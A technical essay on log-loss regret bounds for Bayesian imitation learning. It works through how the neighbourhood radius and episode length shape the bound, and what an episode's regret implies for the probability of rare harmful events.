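# Neighbourhood radius and episode length in log-loss bounds for Bayesian imitation

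## The bound and where its two terms come from

In imitation learning, a machine learning system learns to act by copying a demonstrator, usually a human, from a record of what the demonstrator did. The Bayesian version starts from a set of candidate policies, which are rules that give a probability to each possible next action given everything that has happened so far. Each candidate has a prior probability, fixed before any data arrive. The learner predicts the demonstrator's next action by taking a weighted average of the candidates' predictions, and after each action it shifts weight towards the candidates that gave that action a high probability. The updated weights are the posterior, and the predictor that uses them is the Bayesian imitator. Feder, Urbanke and Fogel note in *The Universality Lens* (2025) that predicting the next word of a human text is a problem of the same form.

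Information theorists have known for decades how to cap the total error of such a predictor. Pick a radius ε and collect every candidate whose predictions cost at most ε more per step than the demonstrator's own. Over n steps,

$$\text{expected total excess loss} \;\le\; -\ln(\text{prior mass of the collected policies}) \;+\; n\varepsilon .$$

A wider radius includes more policies in the neighbourhood, which shrinks the first term, but it also makes the second term grow faster with the length of the demonstration.

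### Log loss in a two-action example

Suppose the demonstrator picks action A with probability 0.8 and action B with probability 0.2 at every step, regardless of what came before. The imitator has two candidates, each with prior probability 0.5. One matches the demonstrator exactly, and the other picks each action with probability 0.5. The imitator's first prediction for A is therefore 0.65, halfway between 0.8 and 0.5.

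Log loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that a predictor gave to the action that occurred. Its unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. If the demonstrator picks A, the imitator's loss is 0.431 nats, where the demonstrator's own probabilities would have lost 0.223. If the demonstrator picks B, the imitator's loss is 1.050 against 1.609, so on that occasion the imitator comes out ahead. Weighting the two cases by 0.8 and 0.2 gives an expected excess of 0.054 nats. This expected excess is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the two distributions:

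$$D(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_a p(a)\,\ln\frac{p(a)}{q(a)} .$$

The KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions agree. It is asymmetric because the average is taken under p alone. If the predictor q gives probability zero to an action the demonstrator sometimes takes, the divergence is infinite, however rare the action. For the fair-coin candidate, the divergence is 0.193 nats per step.

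After a first A, Bayes' rule raises the weight of the matching candidate from 0.5 to 0.615, and the predicted probability that A comes next rises to 0.685. After a first B, the weight falls to 0.286 and the predicted probability of A falls to 0.586.

The learner averages over the candidates because following whichever has fitted best so far can lead to infinite loss. If the candidates included every fixed probability of A from 0 to 1, a learner that followed the best fit would predict A with certainty after seeing a single A, and its loss at the first B would be infinite. Feder and colleagues give two general results in favour of averaging. For any predictor that is not a mixture of the candidates, some mixture does at least as well whichever candidate is the true source. And no other predictor can beat the Bayesian mixture by more than γ nats in expected total loss, except on a set of candidates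 whose prior mass is at most e^−γ. For γ = 5, that set holds less than one percent of the prior, but the demonstrator could still belong to it, so the guarantee's value depends on how well the prior was chosen.

### Why the per-step losses add up

Write P(x) for the probability that the demonstrator produces a whole sequence x of n actions, P_θ(x) for the probability under candidate θ, and w(θ) for the prior. Averaging the candidates over whole sequences gives

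$$Q(x)=\int_\Theta w(\theta)\,P_\theta(x)\,d\theta .$$

The imitator predicts one action at a time, using this same Q. The probability it assigns to the action at step t is Q of the first t actions divided by Q of the first t − 1. The product of these n probabilities is Q(x), because all the other terms cancel. The excess log losses therefore sum to ln(P(x)/Q(x)). The expectation of this sum under the demonstrator is the cumulative regret, R_n below, and it equals D(P‖Q), the KL divergence between the two distributions over whole sequences.

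The identity holds in the two-action example (own calculation). The expected excess is 0.054 nats at the first step and 0.048 at the second, for a total of 0.102. Computing D(P‖Q) directly from the four sequences AA, AB, BA and BB gives the same total. The identity does not require the steps to be independent. Ryabko (2016), in *Universality of Bayesian mixture predictors*, states it for arbitrary processes over a finite set of symbols.

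These papers treat a sequence that arrives regardless of what anyone does with it, such as a text. A human driving a car is in a different position, since each action alters what happens next. The identity survives with one more step (own derivation). Before action a_t, let the environment produce an observation o_t with probability μ(o_t | h_t), where h_t is everything that came earlier. Write π for the demonstrator's policy and π̂ for the imitator's predictions. Then

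$$\ln\frac{P}{Q}=\ln\frac{\prod_t \mu(o_t\mid h_t)\,\pi(a_t\mid h_t,o_t)}{\prod_t \mu(o_t\mid h_t)\,\hat\pi(a_t\mid h_t,o_t)}=\sum_{t=1}^{n}\ln\frac{\pi(a_t\mid h_t,o_t)}{\hat\pi(a_t\mid h_t,o_t)} .$$

The environment's probabilities cancel. They also cancel in the posterior, because every candidate's likelihood contains the same factors, so the imitator needs no model of the environment. The expectation is over the histories that the demonstrator generates, which may differ from those the imitator would generate by acting itself.

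The cancellation requires the demonstrator and the imitator to observe the same things. Suppose a driver hears a siren that is missing from the recording. The driver brakes, and a moment later an ambulance appears in the recording. The braking and the ambulance's appearance have a common cause hidden from the imitator, so the ambulance provides evidence about how the driver responds to sirens, beyond the evidence from the braking. The μ factors then differ between candidates and in general no longer cancel.

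### The derivation

Let Θ_ε be the neighbourhood of candidates with D(P‖P_θ) ≤ nε, and let w(Θ_ε) be its prior mass. This version of "close" averages the divergence over the steps and over the demonstrator's own histories. Stricter versions exist, and the argument works unchanged for any that implies this one. Write w̃ for the prior restricted to the neighbourhood and rescaled to sum to one. Then

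$$\begin{aligned}
R_n &= \mathbb{E}_P\,\ln\frac{P(x)}{\int_{\Theta} w(\theta)P_\theta(x)\,d\theta}\\
&\le \mathbb{E}_P\,\ln\frac{P(x)}{\int_{\Theta_\varepsilon} w(\theta)P_\theta(x)\,d\theta}\\
&= -\ln w(\Theta_\varepsilon)+D\Big(P\,\Big\|\int_{\Theta_\varepsilon}\tilde w(\theta)P_\theta\,d\theta\Big)\\
&\le -\ln w(\Theta_\varepsilon)+\int_{\Theta_\varepsilon}\tilde w(\theta)\,D(P\,\|\,P_\theta)\,d\theta\\
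&\le -\ln w(\Theta_\varepsilon)+n\varepsilon .
\end{aligned}$$

The second line removes every candidate outside the neighbourhood from the average. Probabilities are never negative, so this cannot increase the denominator or decrease the ratio.

The remaining weights sum to w(Θ_ε) rather than to one. Dividing them by this total gives the proper prior w̃, and the total comes out of the logarithm as −ln w(Θ_ε). This is the bound's prior term, and it is large when the prior puts most of its weight on policies unlike the demonstrator.

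The fourth line uses the convexity of KL divergence, by which the divergence from P to a mixture is at most the average of the divergences from P to the mixture's members. The last line replaces each member's divergence with nε, the largest value the neighbourhood allows.

The last two inequalities can be quite loose, as the two-action example shows at n = 2 (own calculation). A radius of 0.193 includes both candidates, so the prior mass is one and the prior term is zero. The true regret is 0.102 nats, but the fourth line gives 0.193 and the fifth 0.385. A radius near zero includes only the matching candidate, so the prior term is ln 2 = 0.693 nats and each step adds almost nothing. The wider radius gives the better bound only for episodes of up to three steps.

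The choice of radius does not affect the imitator, which always averages over all its candidates. The inequality holds at every radius, so an analyst may compute it at many and keep the smallest result. The derivation does not require the demonstrator to be one of the candidates, although Feder and colleagues assume it is. If no candidate is within ε of the demonstrator, the prior mass is zero and the bound at that radius is infinite, so it holds trivially.

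### When the demonstrator itself has prior weight

The bound takes its simplest form when the demonstrator is one of the candidates and has prior weight w > 0. Dropping every other candidate from the mixture gives Q(x) ≥ wP(x) for every sequence x, so the regret is at most −ln w at every n, both on each sequence and on average. Ryabko uses the same fact to show that a mixture's total loss exceeds any component's by at most minus the logarithm of that component's weight. With a million equally weighted candidates, one of them correct, the imitator's expected excess loss is at most 13.8 nats in total, however long it runs.

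A finite list may contain a close match to the demonstrator but no exact one. If a candidate of weight w is within ε per step of the demonstrator, the same deletion gives the bound −ln w + nε. Yang and Barron (1999), in *Information-Theoretic Determination of Minimax Rates of Convergence*, apply this to a finite net, a list of distributions chosen so that every possible source is close to at least one of them. If all members have equal weight, −ln w is the logarithm of the number of members.

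Priors over the real-valued parameters of neural networks are usually continuous, so they give positive probability to intervals but none to single points. If we replace the two candidates of the example with a uniform prior over every probability of A between 0 and 1, the value 0.8 has prior mass zero, so −ln w is infinite and the simple form of the bound is vacuous. A neighbourhood of 0.8 still has positive mass. With a radius of 0.01 nats, it covers values from about 0.74 to 0.85, and −ln of its prior mass is 2.2 nats. With a radius of 0.0001 nats, that term rises to 4.5 nats (own calculation). It goes to infinity as the radius goes to zero, as Feder and colleagues observe for their general setting, though slowly in this one-parameter case.

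Computers store parameters with finite precision, so strictly speaking every network setting could have positive weight. This helps little, because a uniform prior over the bit patterns of a billion 16-bit parameters gives a single setting a negative log weight of about 11 billion nats (own calculation). Many settings may produce the same behaviour, and their combined weight would give a smaller term, but adding up their weights amounts to measuring a neighbourhood again.

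### Earlier forms of the bound

The derivation above is that of Feder and colleagues with the notation changed. They write ε² where ε stands here, divide the regret by n, and take logarithms to base 2. Multiplying their main bound by n and by 0.693 gives the bound on total regret in nats. Their ε² = 0.01 is a radius of 0.0069 nats per step. Their introduction also has a version of the inequality that isn't divided by n, and the ε² there is most naturally read as a radius for the whole sequence.

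The inequality is much older. Yang and Barron state it for an arbitrary prior and independent observations, and trace it to Andrew Barron's 1987 work. It is closely related to the index of resolvability, which measures the best trade-off between how well a model approximates the source and how complex it is. Klusowski, Kontoyiannis and Rush, in *Information Theory, Probability and Statistical Learning*, a volume in Barron's honour, date the index to a 1991 paper by Barron and Thomas Cover.

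Haussler and Opper (1996), in *Mutual Information, Metric Entropy, and Risk in Estimation of Probability Distributions*, prove a version with no radius in it. For independent observations, with D now the divergence for a single observation, their upper bound implies

$$R_n\;\le\;-\ln\int_\Theta w(\theta)\,e^{-nD(P\|P_\theta)}\,d\theta .$$

The formula includes every candidate, discounted exponentially by its total divergence from the source. Restricting it to candidates within ε and replacing each exponent with its worst value, −nε, gives the familiar two terms. In the two-action example at n = 2, the full formula gives 0.174 nats, which is tighter than either of the last two lines of the derivation (own calculation).

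*From ε-entropy to KL-entropy* defines the same quantity, up to scaling, as a Bayesian counterpart of the index of resolvability. This counterpart is the minimum, over all reweightings of the prior, of the average divergence from the source plus a multiple of the reweighting's KL divergence from the prior. When the multiple is 1/n, n times the minimum equals the right-hand side above. Restricting the prior to a neighbourhood is one such reweighting, and its KL divergence from the prior is exactly the bound's prior term, the negative log of the neighbourhood's prior mass (own calculation). So the two-term bound comes from choosing a convenient reweighting instead of the best one.

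For smooth families of independent observations, Bertrand Clarke and Barron worked out the regret itself, up to an error that vanishes as n grows. With d parameters, as Haussler and Opper quote the result,

$$R_n=\frac d2\ln\frac{n}{2\pi}-\frac d2+\frac12\ln\det J-\ln w(\theta^*)+o(1),$$

where θ* marks the true source, w(θ*) is the prior density there, and J is the Fisher information, a matrix that records how sharply the predictions change as the parameters move. This offers a test of how much the two-term bound gives away. For the uniform prior over the probability of A, with n = 1,000, the formula yields 2.95 nats, and the two-term bound at a radius of 0.001 yields 4.33 (own calculation). The bound is loose there by less than a nat and a half. That is reassuring for one parameter and settles nothing about a billion.

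"Regret" has more than one meaning in this literature. In *Asymptotically Minimax Regret by Bayes Mixtures*, Takeuchi and Barron (2024) use it for the excess loss on a particular sequence relative to the candidate that fits that sequence best in hindsight. They call the cumulative regret defined above "expected regret" or "redundancy", and credit Clarke and Barron with showing that its worst case over a smooth family also grows as (d/2) ln n.

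### One radius at two lengths

If a prior puts mass e^−200 on the policies within ε = 0.01 nats per step of the demonstrator, and this mass stays the same as the demonstration lengthens, the first term of the bound, the negative log of that mass, is always 200 nats (own calculation). The second term adds 10 nats over 1,000 steps, for a bound of 210, and 10,000 nats over 1,000,000 steps, for a bound of 10,200.

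The bound on total regret has grown nearly fiftyfold, and 98 percent of it now comes from the tolerance that looked negligible at the start. Someone who tracked only the average loss would still see steady progress, because the bound per step has fallen from 0.21 nats to 0.0102. The true regret may be far smaller, since another radius might give a better bound. Keeping the second term to 10 nats over a million steps requires a radius of 0.00001, which is a thousand times narrower, and the bound then depends on how far below e^−200 the prior mass falls at that radius.

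## Decide how much total error an episode can bear

Whether 10 nats over a million steps is a small error depends on what the imitator is for. The weakest standard is that the average regret per step goes to zero as the demonstration gets longer. A stricter one is that the total regret over an episode, meaning one run of H steps, stays small. Someone worried about accidents cares about particular events, and wants the imitator to almost never wipe a disk or drive onto the pavement if the demonstrator almost never does.

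Proofs in this field often meet only the weakest standard. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) bounds the total divergence between an imitator and a demonstrator over t steps by a quantity that grows as t^(2/3). The bound on average divergence per step therefore goes to zero. At a million steps, t^(2/3) is 10,000, before any constants.

### An average near zero with an even chance of disaster

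Suppose the demonstrator always picks action A over action B, and a Bayesian imitator starts from a uniform prior over the probability of A. After m steps, the imitator still assigns B a probability of 1/(m + 2) at the next step. Its cumulative regret over n steps is ln(n + 1), which is 13.8 nats for a million steps, or an average of 0.000014 nats per step (own calculation).

If the imitator takes over after a million demonstrated steps (m) and acts alone for a million more (H), the probability that it picks A every time is (m + 1)/(m + H + 1), or about one half. If B is an irreversible mistake, the imitator makes it in about half of these episodes, even though the demonstrator never did in a million steps. The regret for the episode is ln 2, or 0.69 nats, which averages less than a millionth of a nat per step. Reducing the chance of any B in the episode to 1 percent would take about 99 million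 demonstrated steps (own calculation).

### From episode regret to the probability of an event

Let K be the KL divergence D(P‖Q) between the demonstrator's and the imitator's distributions over a whole episode. The data-processing inequality, which Gerchinovitz, Ménard and Stoltz (2017), in *Fano's inequality for random variables*, state for a wide family of divergences, is the rule that discarding information can only bring two distributions closer together. So discard everything about the episode except whether some event happened. If the demonstrator causes it with probability p and the imitator with probability q, then

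$$p\ln\frac pq+(1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}\;\le\;K .$$

When the demonstrator never causes the event, p is zero and only −ln(1 − q) remains on the left, so

$$q\;\le\;1-e^{-K}.$$

With K at 0.01 nats, the imitator causes the event in at most 1 percent of episodes. At 1 nat the limit is 63 percent. A tighter limit would need further assumptions, because some imitators reach this one exactly. For example, an imitator that behaves just like the demonstrator for the whole episode with probability e^−K, and otherwise causes the event, has a divergence of K (own calculation). For small K the limit is close to K itself, so the budget in nats is roughly the acceptable probability of the event.

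For an event the demonstrator causes occasionally, one can solve the first inequality numerically for the largest q. A simpler formula comes from the squared Hellinger distance, which adds up the squared differences between the square roots of the two probabilities of each outcome. This distance never exceeds the KL divergence and obeys the same data-processing rule, so √q − √p is at most √K and

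$$q\;\le\;\left(\sqrt p+\sqrt K\right)^2\;\le\;2p+2K$$

If an event has a one-in-a-million chance under the demonstrator and the episode regret is 0.01 nats, the formula caps the event's probability under the imitator at 1.02 percent, and the exact solution caps it at 1.00 percent (own derivation). The event could therefore be ten thousand times more likely under the imitator, even though the regret looks small.

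*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) gives a similar inequality that would limit q to 2p plus the squared Hellinger distance, but its constants are too small. If p is 1 percent and q is 4 percent, the squared distance is 0.0102, so the inequality would cap q at 3.02 percent, which is below its actual value (own calculation).

Many papers go through the total variation distance instead, which is the largest gap between the probabilities that P and Q give to any one event. Two standard inequalities limit it, Pinsker's on the left and Bretagnolle and Huber's on the right:

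$$\mathrm{TV}\le\sqrt{K/2},\qquad \mathrm{TV}\le\sqrt{1-e^{-K}} .$$

Pinsker's upper bound on the difference between two probabilities reaches one at K = 2, where it stops being informative because probabilities never differ by more than one. The Bretagnolle-Huber bound stays below one for every finite K, and Canonne (2022) shows in *A short note on an inequality between KL and TV* that this bound is at most √2 times Pinsker's. Pinsker's bound is tighter up to K = 1.594 nats, according to Sason (2018) in *On $f$-Divergences*.

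| Episode regret K (nats) | Chance of an event the demonstrator never causes, at most | Pinsker: gap for any event, at most | Bretagnolle-Huber: gap for any event, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.0% | 7.1 points | 10.0 points |
| 0.1 | 9.5% | 22.4 points | 30.8 points |
| 1 | 63.2% | 70.7 points | 79.5 points |
| 5 | 99.3% | no information | 99.7 points |

The general inequalities are much looser at small K because they must also hold for events with probability near 50 percent, where a small divergence allows a large shift in probability. The direct bound is therefore the better choice for rare events. At 5 nats, the Bretagnolle-Huber inequality still limits the shift, but only to 99.7 percentage points, which is too loose to help plan a deployment.

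### Why log loss is lenient about forbidden actions

D(P‖Q) averages over what the demonstrator does, so an action the demonstrator never takes affects it only by lowering the probability the imitator gives to other actions. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) gives a one-step example in which the human never acts and the imitator acts with probability ε/2. The divergence from human to imitator is below ε, but the divergence from imitator to human is infinite. Training a Bayesian imitator makes only the first divergence small.

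A developer may use the imitator as a reference and train a second agent to maximise reward while penalising its KL divergence from that reference. If the imitator takes some forbidden sequence of actions with probability q, the second agent can make the sequence certain with a KL divergence of only −ln q nats (own calculation). For q = 1 percent, that is 4.6 nats. If the developer wants the divergence to be at least 20 nats, q has to be below two in a billion, and the event bound guarantees this only when K is about that small too. An imitator used this way therefore needs a far smaller K than one that will act alone.

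Cohen, Hutter and Nanda control the divergence in the opposite direction, with an imitator that asks the human for help when its leading candidates disagree. They also prove directly that events the human is unlikely to cause remain unlikely under the imitator. This result is hard to use for long episodes. Over a million steps, even with the most favourable constants, their bound on an event's probability is below one only if the human causes the event with probability below e^−30,000 (own calculation).

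### When the imitator acts on its own histories

K is an average over the demonstrator's histories, but the event bound also covers histories that the imitator produces when it acts alone, because Q is the distribution over complete episodes that the imitator generates. The imitator generates an episode by sampling each action from its own predictions and then updating as though the demonstrator had taken that action. Drawing one candidate from the posterior at the start and following it throughout gives the same distribution.

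If the imitator drifts into a lane that the demonstrator never uses, its behaviour there adds nothing to K and could be arbitrarily bad. But because the demonstrator never enters that lane, the imitator enters it with probability at most 1 − e^−K, which also bounds the probability of any bad behaviour there.

This is how a bound on whole episodes avoids imitation learning's well-known compounding errors. The older analysis that Foster and colleagues revisit starts from an error rate per step. If each step can earn up to one point, the possible loss grows with the square of H, because a mistake can happen at any of H steps and can spoil all the steps after it. K is a total over the episode, so it already includes the first of these two factors of H.

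The guarantee doesn't hold if the imitator always takes its most probable action instead of sampling, since that produces a distribution different from Q. It also requires the environment to respond to an action the same way regardless of who takes it.

### Turning a budget into a radius

In a single episode, n = H and the second term of the two-term bound is nε. Keeping it within a budget of K nats requires

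$$n\varepsilon\le K,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \varepsilon\le K/n .$$

The table below gives the radii for K = 0.1, which limits the probability of a never-event to 9.5 percent. The last two columns translate each radius into behaviour, assuming a policy uses its whole allowance in the same way at every step (own calculation).

| Steps in the episode | Largest radius ε (nats per step) | Chance of a forbidden action at each step | Shift in a 50-50 choice at each step |
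|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.0001 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.7 points |
| 100,000 | 0.000001 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.07 points |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0000001 | 1 in 10,000,000 | 0.02 points |

Dividing the error budget by ten also divides every radius by ten. At a million steps, the radius of 0.01 that looked reasonable at the end of the last section is 100,000 times too large.

These radii are upper limits, because the allowed error must also cover the prior term, which is the negative log of the neighbourhood's prior mass. For a first episode it almost never will. Even with ε at zero, a bound of 0.1 nats would require the neighbourhood to hold at least e^−0.1, or 90 percent, of the prior mass. Only an analyst who already knew nearly everything about the demonstrator could justify such a prior. Over N episodes the bound includes the prior term only once, so its average per episode can become small. The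 upper limit on the radius doesn't change, because a total of NK nats over n = NH steps still requires ε ≤ K/H.

A budget on total regret over many episodes limits any single episode less tightly. If the cumulative regret over 1,000 episodes is 10 nats, the average is 0.01, but 990 episodes could have zero regret and the other ten 1 nat each. In each of those ten, the limit on the probability of a never-event is 63 percent. At most 100 of the 1,000 episodes can exceed 0.1 nats. For an episode picked at random, the limit is 1 percent, because the average of 1 − e^−K over episodes is never more than its value at the average K (own calculation). This probability is also an average over the demonstrations the imitator might have received, so it can be higher for an unlucky record.

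### Is the worst event too strict a test?

One could object that the event bound treats every nat of error as if it contributed to the worst outcome. An imitator might incur 5 nats of log loss by choosing slightly different synonyms, which would harm nobody. Log loss doesn't distinguish such harmless differences from disastrous ones, so a developer who cares only about task performance might prefer to bound the task score.

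The data-processing inequality also applies to any score between 0 and 1. Gerchinovitz and colleagues prove that the first inequality of this section holds with the two average scores in place of p and q. If the demonstrator always scores 1, the imitator averages at least e^−K, which is 0.905 for K = 0.1. For the same K, the imitator's guaranteed average falls to 0.72 if the demonstrator averages 0.9, and to 0.29 if the demonstrator averages 0.5 (own calculation).

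So switching to a score does not by itself relax the budget. With a tolerance of five percentage points, keeping a never-event below 5 percent requires K ≤ 0.051, while keeping an average score of 0.5 from falling below 0.45 requires K ≤ 0.005, which is ten times stricter (own calculation). The event test is severe in practice because people set a much lower tolerance for disasters than for lost points.

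The demonstrator's randomness accounts for much of the difference. If the demonstrator is deterministic, any departure from its behaviour has probability zero under the demonstrator, so the expected loss on a score between 0 and R is at most R(1 − e^−K) (own derivation). Foster and colleagues prove a similar bound of 4R times the squared Hellinger distance. For a random demonstrator, they add a term proportional to the square root of that squared distance. This term is smaller when the demonstrator's total score varies little from episode to episode.

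The largest acceptable K also depends on the range R. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of mathematics problems marked right or wrong, where R is 1 however long the solution is. If every step can earn a point, R equals H. Guaranteeing a loss of at most one point over 1,000 steps then requires K to be at most about 0.001 for a deterministic demonstrator. For a random demonstrator, Pinsker's inequality requires K to be at most 0.000002 (own calculation).

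Foster and colleagues tested the effect of episode length by training networks to copy other networks, rescaling scores so that the total did not grow with length. In a simulated walking task and an Atari game, longer episodes did not noticeably increase the loss. The loss grew with length in a task of closing brackets in the right order, which they attribute to longer sequences requiring a more complex demonstrator. Each imitator was a single trained network, so the results support the link between episode-level closeness and score but do not test the Bayesian bound.

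Both kinds of guarantee compare the imitator with the demonstrator as recorded, slips included. If a human slips with probability 0.001 at each step, 63 percent of thousand-step episodes contain at least one slip, and a perfect imitator slips just as often (own calculation). Matching a slip-free version of the human from recordings alone is much harder. In the model that Sriraman and colleagues study, the number of recordings needed can grow exponentially with episode length.

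We only need to bound the average regret per step in a low-stakes setting, which Paul Christiano defines in *Low-stakes alignment* as one where we care very little about any small number of decisions. Suppose a human keeps acting, and the imitator's suggestion at each step scores between 0 and 1 without affecting what comes next. By Pinsker's inequality, an average regret of ε lowers the average score by at most √(ε/2), however long the episode is. At ε = 0.01, that is about 0.07 (own calculation).

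A bounded score is the wrong measure where the rarest outcomes are the worst. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda argue that a rise in an event's probability from one in a billion to 1 percent should trouble us much more than a rise from 1 to 2 percent, since humans presumably have good reason to keep an event as rare as one in a billion. Log loss reflects little of this difference, because the smallest episode regret compatible with the first rise is 0.010 nats and the smallest compatible with the second is 0.003 nats (own calculation).

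## Choose what "close to the demonstrator" means

A policy that has a 1 in 10,000 chance of taking a forbidden action at every step diverges by 0.0001 nats per step from a demonstrator who never takes it. Most policies' errors vary more from step to step. One might copy a driver perfectly on ordinary roads but make mistakes at a junction the driver rarely reaches, while another might start badly and improve as it learns the driver's habits. Whether these policies count as close to the demonstrator depends on whether we measure divergence at the worst step, on the average step or over the whole episode.

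### Three neighbourhoods and how they nest

Let h be everything that precedes an action, including the latest observation. The per-step divergence of candidate θ after h compares what the demonstrator would do next with what the candidate would do:

$$d_\theta(h)=D\big(\pi(\cdot\mid h)\,\big\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid h)\big).$$

Let D(θ) = D(P‖P_θ) be the candidate's divergence over a whole sequence of n steps, with demonstrator and candidate acting in the same environment. The three neighbourhoods are then

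$$\begin{aligned}
\text{worst-case per-step:}\quad & W_\varepsilon=\{\theta:\ d_\theta(h)\le\varepsilon\ \text{for every possible } h\},\\
\text{average per-step:}\quad & A_\varepsilon=\Big\{\theta:\ \tfrac1n\textstyle\sum_{t=1}^{n}\mathbb{E}_P\,d_\theta(h_t)\le\varepsilon\Big\},\\
\text{sequence-level:}\quad & S_\delta=\{\theta:\ D(\theta)\le\delta\}.
\end{aligned}$$

The worst-case condition applies after every history that could occur, including those that follow a mistake the demonstrator never makes. The other two weight each history by how often the demonstrator produces it. To bound the error of a single prediction, Feder and colleagues replace the average set with one specific to a particular history. A candidate that belongs to the sets for all histories is in the worst-case neighbourhood. Foster and colleagues define their policy covers with a stricter per-step condition that limits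 the log ratio for each action separately.

If d_θ(h) is at most ε after every history, any average of it is at most ε too, so the worst-case set lies inside the average set. A candidate's divergence over a whole sequence is, like the imitator's, the sum of its expected per-step divergences. In symbols,

$$D(\theta)=\sum_{t=1}^{n}\mathbb{E}_P\,d_\theta(h_t),\qquad\text{and so}\qquad W_\varepsilon\;\subseteq\;A_\varepsilon\;=\;S_{n\varepsilon}.$$

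At a given n, the average per-step set of radius ε and the sequence-level set of radius δ = nε contain exactly the same policies, so their prior masses are equal and the bounds −ln w(A_ε) + nε and −ln w(S_δ) + δ are equal too. The nε term grows with n because it expresses a total as a per-step rate multiplied by n. The choices that affect the bound are whether to use the worst case or the average, and whether to hold ε or δ fixed as n grows.

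### A rare fork and a policy that learns

Suppose a candidate matches the human everywhere except at one fork, which the human reaches in one episode out of a thousand. There the human always turns left, and the candidate turns left with probability e^−5, or 0.7 percent. Its divergence at the fork is 5 nats. Its expected divergence over the whole episode is 0.001 × 5 = 0.005 nats, while its worst-case radius is 5. The sequence-level set with radius 0.005 therefore includes a policy that almost always takes the wrong turn at the fork. This is consistent with the limits on accidents derived from episode regret, because the policy takes a wrong turn in fewer than one episode in a thousand.

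A worst-case analysis can include this candidate only if ε is at least 5, which makes the linear term at least 5,000 nats over 1,000 steps.

Suppose the human picks action A with probability 0.8 at every step, and an adaptive candidate starts each episode with a uniform prior over that probability and updates after each step. Its divergence is 0.193 nats at the first step and falls to roughly 1/(2t) at step t. The total is 2.95 nats over 1,000 steps and 6.4 over a million, so nearly half of the million-step total comes from the first thousand (own calculation). Feder and colleagues derive the same kind of decline for a Bayesian mixture under independent observations. The excess loss at step n is about k/(2n), where k is the effective number of parameters, meaning the number of directions in parameter space that matter to behaviour at that amount of data.

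The table compares these two candidates with the policy that errs evenly (own calculation).

| Policy | Steps | Whole episode (nats) | Average step (nats) | Worst step (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errs evenly | 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| Errs evenly | 1,000,000 | 100 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| Wrong at a rare fork | 1,000 | 0.005 | 0.000005 | 5 |
| Wrong at a rare fork | 1,000,000 | 0.005 | 0.000000005 | 5 |
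| Adapts to the human | 1,000 | 2.95 | 0.00295 | 5.0 |
| Adapts to the human | 1,000,000 | 6.4 | 0.0000064 | 10.6 |

The adapting policy's worst step comes after a history in which the human has picked B every time. The policy then gives B a probability near 1, though the human still prefers A. The human has about one chance in 10^698 of producing such a history over 1,000 steps, but it sets the worst-case radius at 5.0 nats.

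Lengthening the episode can move a policy into or out of the neighbourhood, depending on which radius we hold fixed. If we hold δ at 10 nats, the evenly erring policy is inside at 1,000 steps and far outside at a million, while the adapting policy is inside at both lengths. If we hold the average radius ε at 0.001, the evenly erring policy is inside at every length, while the adapting policy is outside at 1,000 steps and inside at a million. With ε fixed, a policy can therefore keep making errors forever and still count as close. Fixing δ eventually excludes such a policy but keeps those whose errors die out fast enough.

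### Per-step radii depend on what counts as a step

Take m consecutive steps and treat them as one larger step, so that the demonstration has n/m steps instead of n. The demonstrator and the candidate still give every sequence the same probabilities as before, so D(θ) and δ are unchanged. The average radius becomes

$$\frac{\delta}{n/m}=m\cdot\frac{\delta}{n}=m\varepsilon .$$

For a text of 1,000 words and 6,000 characters, a radius of 0.01 nats per word allows a total of 10 nats, while 0.01 nats per character allows 60. Language models work with tokens, which are pieces of text between characters and words in length, and each model family splits text differently. Foster and colleagues point out that a policy that picks one token at a time can represent any distribution over sequences, so the choice of tokens doesn't limit which texts a policy can produce. But it does change the meaning of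 "nats per step", so a radius quoted per token is hard to interpret without the number of tokens.

Some texts, however, can be tokenized in several ways, and a model may give probability to tokenizations that never appear in the training data. The divergence over tokens then exceeds the divergence over texts, because discarding token boundaries can only bring two distributions closer together. So δ is the same for tokens and texts only when each text corresponds to a single token sequence.

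Merging steps affects the worst-case set less predictably. After any history, the divergence over m merged steps is at most mε, but it can be much smaller because a history with high divergence may be unlikely to arise within the merged block. If we merge a whole episode with a fixed start into one step, the only history left is the start. The fork policy's worst-case radius then drops from 5 nats to 0.005, and the worst-case neighbourhood becomes the same as the sequence-level one.

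Adding trivial steps lowers the average radius. If a robot's controller records the human's hand position five times as often, and the hand rarely moves between readings, most of the new steps are easy to predict. The average radius then falls to about a fifth of its previous value, although nobody's behaviour has changed.

### A bound with no radius in it

Since the neighbourhoods disagree about which policies are close, it helps to have a bound that doesn't need one. Haussler and Opper's radius-free formula for independent observations carries over to a human whose actions depend on what came before. Let v be any probability density over the candidates, chosen without looking at the demonstration. Then for each sequence x,

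$$\ln\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}\;\le\;-\ln\int v(\theta)\,\frac{w(\theta)\,P_\theta(x)}{v(\theta)\,P(x)}\,d\theta\;\le\;\int v(\theta)\left[\ln\frac{v(\theta)}{w(\theta)}+\ln\frac{P(x)}{P_\theta(x)}\right]d\theta .$$

The first inequality leaves out any candidates to which v gives no weight. The second is Jensen's inequality, by which minus the logarithm of an average is at most the average of minus the logarithms. Taking the expectation over the demonstrator's sequences gives

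$$R_n\;\le\;D(v\,\|\,w)+\int v(\theta)\,D(\theta)\,d\theta .$$

The right-hand side is small when v stays near the prior and also favours candidates near the demonstrator. Write Z for the prior average of e^−D(θ), and v* for the density w(θ)e^−D(θ)/Z. Substituting these shows that the right-hand side equals D(v‖v*) − ln Z. It is smallest when v = v*, and so

$$R_n\;\le\;-\ln\int_\Theta w(\theta)\,e^{-D(\theta)}\,d\theta .$$

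Zhang (2006) proves the duality used in this step in *From ε-entropy to KL-entropy* and applies it to independent observations. The derivation above doesn't need independence, because D(θ) is a divergence over whole sequences.

As in the independent case, keeping only the candidates within a radius, here those with D(θ) ≤ δ, gives back the neighbourhood bound:

$$R_n\;\le\;-\ln w(S_\delta)+\delta .$$

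Setting δ = nε gives the two-term bound for the average set. The bound also holds for the worst-case set, whose prior mass is no higher.

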